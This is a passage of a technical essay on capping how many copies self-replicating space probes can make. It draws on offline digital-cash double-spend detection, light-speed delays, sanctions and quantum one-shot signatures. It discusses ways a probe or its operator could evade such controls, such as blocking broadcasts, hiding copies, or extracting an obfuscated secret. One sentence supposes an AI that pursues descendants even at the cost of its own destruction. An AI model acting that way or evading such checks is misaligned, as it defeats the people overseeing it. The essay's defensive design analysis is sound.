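Senn, Judmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, compared 36 designs for digital payment systems. They distinguish two ways of enforcing rules on users, including rules against money laundering. A system can prevent violations through built-in limits, detect them later and punish the user, or do both. They call the second approach "detect-and-sanction" and note that it needs reliable identification and a credible threat.

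*Secure and Privacy-preserving CBDC Offline Payments using a Secure Element*, by Androulaki, De Caro and colleagues, combines prevention with later detection for offline payments. A tamper-resistant chip deletes each token when its owner spends it. The token also carries an encrypted history of its payments. If two copies reach the bank, an auditor finds the last point their histories share and decrypts the identity of whoever spent the token twice. The chip is meant to make fraud rare and expensive, because the threat of punishment may not stop a state or someone who wants to damage the currency.

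Beer, Zingg and colleagues (2024), in *PayOff*, likewise assume that somebody will eventually break a secure element. Each payment in their system includes a tag,

tag = identity + *c* × *r*,

where *c* is different for every payment and *r* is a secret number that depends on the wallet's key and payment counter. One tag reveals nothing because *r* is unknown. If the owner rolls the wallet back and pays again with the same counter value, *r* is the same in both tags, and the bank can solve for the identity. For example, tags of 57 with *c* = 3 and 82 with *c* = 8 give *r* = (82 − 57)/(8 − 3) = 5, so the identity is 57 − 15 = 42. Unlike the 1988 coin, this leaves nothing to the shops' random choices.

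The bank can identify the cheat only after two recipients have reconnected. It treats the first payment it hears about as genuine, even if the other was made earlier. Honest recipients keep their money whether the bank treats it as genuine or counterfeit, so a cheat could send counterfeit money to accomplices. Beer and colleagues therefore require anyone who receives counterfeit money to disclose how it arrived. Wallets also expire unless they contact the bank periodically, which stops recipients from delaying disclosure indefinitely.

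Their prototype needed about 0.3 seconds of computing on the user's device per payment. The messages grow the longer users stay offline, from a few kilobytes after some days to more than a contactless link can comfortably carry after a month. Senn and colleagues conclude that nobody has implemented any of the offline designs they reviewed as a complete system, so there is no practical experience of how well the combination deters fraud.

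Jager recommends this kind of layering for the digital euro, but warns that slower detection gives a cheat more time to profit and escape. An attacker may even disconnect devices to delay detection. When probes are at different stars, detection takes years even without such interference.

### When two uses can come to light

Suppose two probes use the same licence at the same moment, as measured in the frame of the stars, at sites *L* light-years apart. Each verifier immediately broadcasts a signed record. The two records first meet halfway between the sites after

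*L*/2*c* years,

and each site hears of the other use after *L*/*c* years. An observer at the midpoint cannot speed this up, because a warning from there takes another *L*/2*c* years to reach either site. If one use comes more than *L*/*c* years after the other, the record can arrive in time for the verifier to refuse the licence.

The broadcasts would not be a great burden, since records of Wiley's 100 billion replications, at about two kilobytes each, would take up roughly 200 terabytes. The greater difficulty is that an operator can block the antenna. In PayOff, each wallet's payments form a sequence, so the bank can notice that some are missing if the owner goes on dealing with honest users. Numbered licences would show gaps in the same way. Beer and colleagues accept that they can't detect counterfeit money that the recipient hides and never spends. Such money does little harm, but a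 hidden probe can keep reproducing without ever dealing with anyone.

If the records get through, detection may come early enough to prevent the extra daughter. Freitas's design takes 500 years to build a probe, so if two sites are less than 500 light-years apart, evidence of the conflict would reach each site before its daughter was complete. A second lock on the final stage of assembly could then stop one of them. To choose which, the verifiers would need a rule that both could apply without further messages, such as letting the daughter with the lower-numbered key proceed.

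### How far a family can grow in the meantime

A single-copy licence used twice produces one extra daughter, which needs its own licence to reproduce. If a parent gives the same replication budget to two daughters, the excess cannot exceed that budget. The damage is much worse if the flaw that allowed the reuse is part of the blueprint, because every descendant can then reuse licences too.

In this worst case, a family that doubles every *τ* years has 2<sup>*L*/(*cτ*)</sup> members at each of the conflicting sites by the time the news arrives. Nobody knows what *τ* would be. The table shows results for 1,000 years, about one generation in Freitas's design, and for 100 years, which assumes much faster machines.

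The exponential count ignores travel. Probes moving at speed *v* can't get farther than *vL*/*c* light-years from where they started before the news arrives, so the number of stars they can reach is at most

(4/3)π × *n* × (*vL*/*c*)<sup>3</sup>,

where *n* is the number of stars per cubic light-year. The last column assumes a tenth of the speed of light and the local density of 0.004.

| Distance between uses | Both known at midpoint | Known at other site | Family size, doubling every 1,000 years | Family size, doubling every 100 years | Stars within reach |
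|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 5 years | 10 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 light-years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 2 | 1,024 | 17,000 |
| 30,000 light-years | 15,000 years | 30,000 years | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> | 450 million |

At ten light-years, news of the reuse arrives long before the extra daughter can reproduce. At 1,000 light-years, the outcome depends on how fast the probes build, since the slower family has doubled once by then and the faster one ten times. At 30,000 light-years, the exponential formula gives the faster family more members than there are atoms in the observable universe, so travel limits its growth instead. The number of stars it can reach grows with the cube of the distance, which is much slower than exponential growth but still amounts to hundreds of millions of stars.

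Even this ceiling is too high, because a sphere 3,000 light-years in radius extends beyond the crowded part of the Galaxy's disc, and probes have to stop to build. If each flight covered ten light-years and each stop lasted 1,000 years, the family would spread only about 270 light-years in 30,000 years, through a region containing some 340,000 stars. Additional probes would have to settle around the same stars.

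### Punishing a probe

A bank that identifies a cheat can freeze an account, demand the money back or go to court, but a probe has no account, and nobody can recover the metal in a daughter probe that has already left. Sanctions may fail even for money, according to Kent, because the cheat may have used up the proceeds or fled, each agent can claim not to have known what the others were doing, and a saboteur may not care about being caught. These reasons all apply to probes, and two probes that hold copies of one licence might both be truthful in claiming they didn't know.

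Delay also weakens the threat of punishment. If an operator discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, a punishment ten years away must be about 10 per cent larger to have the same effect as an immediate one. At 1,000 years it must be about 21,000 times larger, and at 30,000 years no possible punishment would be large enough. Some machines might not discount the future at all, but deterrence would still require them to predict the punishment and choose their actions to avoid it. Simple control software does neither, and an AI whose only goal was to have many descendants might accept its own destruction to achieve that.

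Force may also come too late. A warning travelling at the speed of light will always overtake slower probes. If descendants leave a site at a tenth of the speed of light and a warning follows 30,000 years later, it reaches them after about 3,300 years. A spacecraft that set out with the warning and travelled at the probes' speed would never catch them, and one travelling twice as fast would need 30,000 years. It would also have to find every branch of descendants.

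### Refusing licences from a failed lineage

Detection provides evidence of where the licensing system failed. Two conflicting histories agree up to the probe that signed twice, so an investigator knows where to start looking. If several such probes share a verifier design, the issuer can stop licensing that design. This is useful even if every case was an accident and there is nobody to punish.

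An issuer or neighbour could also send a revocation to other verifiers, which could then refuse any licence that passed through the exposed key. The revocation should contain the two conflicting signatures, so that verifiers don't have to trust the sender. Beer and colleagues suggest a similar requirement for a central bank, which could otherwise accuse innocent users of double spending.

The evidence is most effective when only one probe is faulty, because its descendants may have sound verifiers that would stop further construction once the evidence reached them. Chaum and colleagues describe a scheme in which a customer withdraws a batch of coins marked with hidden numbers, and spending any coin twice reveals numbers that let shops recognise the others. A batch of licences could be marked the same way, so that verifiers could also refuse the unused licences after one had been reused.

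But refusing a whole lineage also punishes descendants that did nothing wrong. If the first daughter in a family that doubles for 13 generations signs twice by accident, a strict rule could cut off half of the 8,192 probes. PayOff limits this spread by no longer treating money as counterfeit once a recipient comes forward and explains where it came from. A probe that reported its own conflicting licence could likewise receive a new one. That would encourage cooperation, because a lineage could keep its permission by reporting the conflict.

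If every descendant's verifier is faulty, neighbours can stop the lineage only by withholding things it needs from others, such as budget transfers or verifier chips made at the origin. A lineage that makes its own chips and ignores licences needs neither, so it would keep building.

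## Quantum tokens that cannot be copied

Detection often comes too late to stop reuse, and a protected counter prevents reuse only until someone breaks into the chip. The underlying problem is that a private key is ordinary data, so anyone who can read it can copy it. Quantum mechanics allows a kind of key that even an owner with full access to the hardware cannot copy.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

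A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩ or a superposition of the two, *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |*a*|<sup>2</sup> and 1 with probability |*b*|<sup>2</sup>. Afterwards the qubit is in the state matching the result, and the original superposition is lost.

The no-cloning theorem states that no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek proved it in 1982, and Dennis Dieks proved it independently the same year. The proof relies on quantum processes being linear, which means that a machine given a combination of states produces the same combination of the matching outputs.

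1. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly. Given a blank second qubit, it turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩.
2. Now give it the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. By linearity, it must produce (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.
3. Two true copies would instead be (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2.
4. These states differ. Measuring both qubits always gives matching results in the first state, but only half the time in the second. The machine has therefore failed to copy the superposition.

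Around 1970, the physicist Stephen Wiesner devised banknotes that use quantum states to prevent forgery, but he did not publish the idea until 1983. Each note has a serial number and a row of qubits, and the bank puts each qubit at random into one of four states: |0⟩, |1⟩, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 or (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The bank keeps a secret list of these states, so it can check a note without disturbing it. For each qubit, a forger who doesn't know the state has at most a three in four chance of producing two that both pass. For a note with 100 qubits, the chance is at most about three in ten trillion. Only someone with the list can check a note, so a probe would have to send the qubits home or carry the list, and anyone who read the list could make more notes.

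*On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) describes the stronger versions that followed. In public-key quantum money, anyone can check a note but only the mint can make one. In quantum lightning, anyone can make a note, but even its maker cannot produce two with the same serial number. Licences need quantum lightning's guarantee if probes make their own tokens, because the no-cloning theorem does not stop someone who knows how to prepare a state from preparing it twice. However, checking a quantum banknote does not destroy it, so a probe could show its verifier the same note again.

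### Keys that signing destroys

Amos, Georgiou and colleagues (2020), in *One-Shot Signatures and Applications to Hybrid Quantum/Classical Authentication*, proposed a token that its owner uses up by signing. A one-shot signature scheme has three procedures:

Generate → public key, quantum private key

Sign(quantum private key, message) → signature

Verify(public key, message, signature) → accept or reject.

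The public key, the message and the signature are all ordinary data, so only the signer needs a quantum computer. The scheme is secure if no feasible quantum computation can produce a public key and valid signatures under that key on two different messages, except with negligible probability. This must hold even if the owner generated the key and controls all the hardware.

The basic idea uses a hash function for which nobody can find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash.

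1. The signer's quantum computer prepares a superposition of all possible inputs and computes all their hashes at once.
2. It measures only the hash and obtains a random value *y*. What remains is a superposition of all the inputs whose hash is *y*.
3. The value *y* becomes the public key, and the superposition becomes the private key.
4. To sign the bit 0 or 1, the computer steers the superposition towards inputs that begin with that bit, and then measures it. The resulting input is the signature.
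5. A verifier checks that the signature begins with the right bit and that its hash is *y*.

Suppose the inputs with hash *y* are 0010, 0111, 1001 and 1100. Signing 0 might give 0010, which removes the other three inputs from the superposition. To sign 1 as well, the owner would have to find 1001 or 1100 some other way, which would mean finding a collision. Generating another key would not help, because the new key would almost certainly have a different *y*.

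Copying the private key would also produce a collision. *Quantum Fire with Delegated Cloning* (2026) explains that, in a recent scheme, someone who measured two copies of the key would almost certainly get two different signatures for the same public key. Anyone who could copy the key could therefore forge signatures.

The steering in step 4 is the hard part. With typical hash functions, the superposition appears to be no more useful than a single input. The signer needs an extra program that can restore the superposition after a measurement gives the wrong bit, without revealing enough to find a collision.

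### A flawed proof and a new construction

Amos and colleagues designed such a program and offered a proof of security in an idealised setting, where everyone can run the program but nobody can look inside it. They retracted the proof after Bartusek found an error in it in 2023. The error does not provide a way to break the scheme, but Shmueli and Zhandry argue that the same method probably cannot repair the proof, because it gives only weak results for problems whose solutions are short and easy to confirm. Finding a collision is such a problem, since a collision is two inputs and anyone can confirm it by hashing both.

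Shmueli and Zhandry's 2025 construction was the first with a valid proof. It scrambles each input with a secret permutation, takes the first part of the result as the hash *y*, and uses the rest to pick a point from a set specific to *y*. Each set consists of the solutions to a system of linear equations, which lets the signer test and restore the superposition. The sets for different hashes are unrelated, so an attacker has no overall pattern to exploit. In the idealised setting, they proved that finding a collision is at least as hard as finding one in a random function that maps exactly two inputs to each output. Earlier work had shown that this is hard even for quantum computers.

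A real probe would have to carry the programs, and its owner could inspect them. Shmueli and Zhandry therefore use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide how the programs work. An obfuscator makes a program hard to understand without changing its outputs. This type guarantees that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from.

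The proof assumes that such obfuscation is secure, that one-way functions exist, and that learning with errors is hard. Learning with errors is the problem of solving a large system of linear equations that contain small random errors. Researchers have studied these assumptions widely but have not proved them.

### Making the keys smaller

The first scheme needed enormous keys. Cryptographers measure security by a number λ, chosen so that an attack takes about 2<sup>λ</sup> steps. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) gives the first scheme's key size as on the order of λ<sup>12</sup> qubits as written, and λ<sup>4</sup> after a better analysis. The paper's own scheme needs on the order of λ<sup>2</sup>. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) reduced this to λ in the idealised setting, and to λ or λ<sup>2</sup>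 with real programs, depending on the assumptions. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only the scale of the reductions.

| Scheme | Qubits per key | With λ = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| First construction, as written | λ<sup>12</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| First construction, better analysis | λ<sup>4</sup> | 268 million |
| Huang and Vaikuntanathan | λ<sup>2</sup> | 16,384 |
| Shmueli and Zhandry's smallest | λ | 128 |

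Much of the saving comes from signing a whole message with one quantum state instead of a separate state for each bit. In Shmueli and Zhandry's version, the signer measures all the message bits together. About half match the message by chance, and the signer corrects the others in parallel. Keys cannot shrink much further, because an attacker could find a much shorter key by trying every possibility.

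Huang and Vaikuntanathan also removed a small chance that signing would fail. Such a failure would waste a probe's licence. The two groups combined their results in *Uncloneable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Huang, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026), which explains that long-lived quantum memory is likely to remain one of a quantum computer's scarcest resources.

### The same protocol with two kinds of key

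Nonces drawn by a verifier prevent replay, but someone has to sign each one, and an issuer at another star takes years to reply. A signer on board the probe could reply immediately, but it would need a limit on how often it could sign, which one-shot keys would provide.

1. Before launch, the probe generates *N* key pairs. The issuer signs a certificate for each public key.
2. When the probe wants to build a daughter, its verifier draws a random nonce.
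3. The probe signs the nonce with one of its certified keys and gives the verifier the signature, the public key and the issuer's certificate.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, erases the nonce and unlocks construction of one daughter.

With classical keys, this does not limit the number of daughters, because the probe can copy private key 1 before using it and send the copy to a sister probe. Suppose the verifier at star A draws the nonce 58213 and the verifier at star B draws 90467. Each probe signs its own verifier's nonce with key 1, and both verifiers accept. The probes can repeat this at every star and never use up the *N* keys.

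With one-shot keys, signing 58213 destroys private key 1, and nobody could have copied it beforehand, so the probe at B cannot use that key to sign 90467. If *N* keys authorised *N* + 1 daughters, the verifiers would have accepted signatures on *N* + 1 different nonces, so at least one key would have signed two of them. The security of the scheme rules this out. *N* tokens therefore authorise at most *N* daughters, however far apart the verifiers are, and no messages need to pass between stars.

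The verifiers do not need a list of used keys, because a used key cannot sign a new nonce. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, point out that a purely classical scheme would need global agreement, such as a blockchain, to prevent reuse.

The nonce is still necessary because the signature is ordinary data. If every verifier accepted a signature on the fixed message "build one daughter", a probe could sign it once and send valid copies of the signature everywhere, even though the private key no longer existed. A signature on the nonce 58213 works only while a verifier is waiting for that number.

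Restoring an old backup could make the verifier wait for 58213 again. To prevent this, the verifier should keep the pending nonce only in memory that goes blank when the power fails, and draw a new one after every restart. It then needs no permanent counter, though a power cut at the wrong moment wastes a token. The probe could avoid that loss by signing the nonce together with the public key of the daughter's chip, which lets the verifier tie the permission to that chip, as it can with a counter.

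### What the protocol still has to trust

One-shot keys cannot compensate for a missing verifier, or for sister verifiers that draw the same nonces.

The issuer must also sign its certificates with a method that resists quantum computers, since every probe that uses these tokens has one. Hash-based signatures would work.

The obfuscation is further from being usable. Muraleedharan and colleagues, at the companies BTQ Technologies and QPerfect, designed complete quantum circuits for generating keys and signing with them, but left out the obfuscation. They judged its overhead still too large for their design, although the best obfuscated programs now grow only slightly faster in size than the originals.

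They also found two ways to attack their simplified version. Someone who knows a public key could make another copy of the private key by starting the key generator from that value instead of from all possible values. Hiding more of the generator inside the obfuscated program would prevent this. An attacker could also use entanglement to link the inputs of two runs, so that both produce the same public key and each leaves a usable private key. This attack would still work after the obfuscation, so the generator would need further protection. A probe's operator could spend centuries looking for such weaknesses.

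All keys in the system also depend on one secret inside the obfuscated program. Muraleedharan and colleagues warn that any leak of information about it could allow forged signatures. Whoever creates the program must destroy the secret afterwards. The issuer could do this itself, because it can already grant as many licences as it likes. But every probe would carry the same program, so an attacker who extracted the secret from one copy could make every token in the family reusable.

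### Certifying new tokens without the issuer

A probe that runs out of tokens can generate more keys and send the public keys to the issuer, which sends back certificates. The request and the certificates are ordinary messages, so nobody has to transport quantum states between stars, but the probe still has to wait for a round trip.

A certified key can also certify other keys. Amos and colleagues describe "budget signatures", in which a key has a total budget and can sign two new public keys whose budgets add up to no more than that total. Signing destroys the old key. A replication budget could work the same way.

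1. A parent has a one-shot key with a budget of seven and wants to give its daughter three units.
2. The daughter's chip generates a key pair, and the parent generates a new pair for itself.
3. The parent's verifier draws a nonce. The old key signs one message that contains the nonce, the daughter's public key with a budget of three, and the parent's new public key with a budget of three. The remaining unit covers the daughter herself.
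4. The verifier checks the sum and unlocks construction.

Restoring the parent from a backup does not bring back the old quantum key, so the parent cannot grant the same units again. With a classical key, only the parent's protected hardware prevents a second grant. Any other verifier can check the chain of signatures from the issuer's certificate to the latest key, and the chain cannot fork because each key signs only once.

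This lets a family divide its stock locally but not increase it, and only the issuer can add to the total. If a key could certify two successors that each had its full budget, the number of permitted copies would grow without limit. The issuer could put 100 billion units on a single key to save memory, but losing that key would end the programme.

Amos and colleagues note that quantum data cannot be backed up, so a probe that loses its quantum token loses the licence for good. However, a probe can prove that it has given up a working token by using it to sign a cancellation. The issuer could then safely grant a replacement to another probe. A probe can't sign a cancellation with a decayed token, so the issuer would have to treat that licence as lost.

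The owner can check in advance whether a token has decayed. The definition in *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (2026) includes a test that shows whether a token is valid and returns a token afterwards. A parent could run this test before deciding whether to launch a daughter.

### How long quantum memories last

A qubit gradually loses its superposition through contact with its surroundings, over a period roughly measured by its coherence time. *Practical quantum tokens* (2026) reports up to 18 hours for a memory based on rare-earth elements, the longest among these recent results. *90%-Efficient Optical Storage in a Rare-Earth Crystal with a Low-Loss Impedance-Matched Cavity* (2026) cites progress in such materials from six hours in 2015 to more than ten in 2025, as well as a 2021 experiment that stored light for one hour. Other hardware has shorter records. *Long-time storage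 of entangled logical states in decoherence-free subspaces* (2026) cites an estimate of more than an hour for a single trapped ion, and *Quantum-Memory Forensics for Tampered Quantum Seals* (2026) lists 63 seconds for spins in diamond and just over 0.3 milliseconds for a superconducting qubit.

These records do not mean that anyone has stored a useful token for 18 hours. A probe could generate its keys inside the memory instead of storing light, so the coherence time is the more relevant limit. However, the usable time is shorter. For two possible applications, *Quantum-Memory Forensics for Tampered Quantum Seals* calculates usable times between 0.7 and 36 per cent of the coherence time, or between about seven minutes and six and a half hours for a coherence time of 18 hours.

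Those calculations are for one qubit. If the 128 qubits of a small key failed independently and a single failure spoiled the key, the key would last only about 1/128 as long as one qubit.

A flight of ten light-years at a tenth of the speed of light takes 100 years, nearly 50,000 times the 18-hour record. Adding the 500 years of preparation in Freitas's design raises that to almost 300,000 times. Quantum memories would therefore need active error correction, which spreads the state of one qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks for errors without measuring the state. This does not violate the no-cloning theorem, because the physical qubits together hold only one copy of the state.

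Google demonstrated such a memory in 2024. It spread one qubit over 101 physical qubits, and the protected qubit lasted about 0.3 milliseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical one. Each step up in code size roughly halved the error rate. If this continued, about 40 more steps would extend the lifetime to a century, using about 15,000 physical qubits for each protected one. However, in a simpler test with larger codes, bursts of errors about once an hour stopped the improvement. Engineers would have to eliminate or correct these bursts.

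### Replacing tokens before they decay

A probe could also avoid storing any one key for centuries. Drake's slides *one-shot signatures* (2024) propose refreshing a private key before it decays by using it to sign a new public key. The new key takes over the licence and the old one no longer exists, so refreshing creates no extra permission.

A daughter that refreshed a key every hour during 600 years of flight and preparation would make about 5.3 million signatures. With Muraleedharan and colleagues' parameters and λ = 128, a public key and signature together take up about eight kilobytes, so the full chain would be about 43 gigabytes. Amos and colleagues suggest that a short cryptographic proof might replace such a chain.

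Reliability is a bigger problem than storage space for the chain. For a 90 per cent chance of still having a valid key after 600 years, the chance of losing it at each refresh must be below about one in 50 million. The probe can reduce the risk by testing each new key before it signs with the old one. But Muraleedharan and colleagues' formulas suggest that generating each key takes roughly half a million error-corrected qubits and 40 trillion operations at λ = 128, ignoring constant factors and the obfuscation. Refreshing therefore removes the need for long storage but requires a large quantum computer that keeps working throughout the journey.

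Alternatively, the daughter could generate her key after arriving and ask her parent to certify it. At ten light-years, the exchange takes 20 years, and only the parent has to preserve a quantum key during the flight. The parent could keep it in a permanent base, where power, cooling and repairs would be easier to provide than on a spacecraft.

If the memory fails anyway, the family loses permitted copies but gains no extra ones, because a decayed one-shot key cannot sign. A damaged counter is less safe because it may make a used licence look unused.
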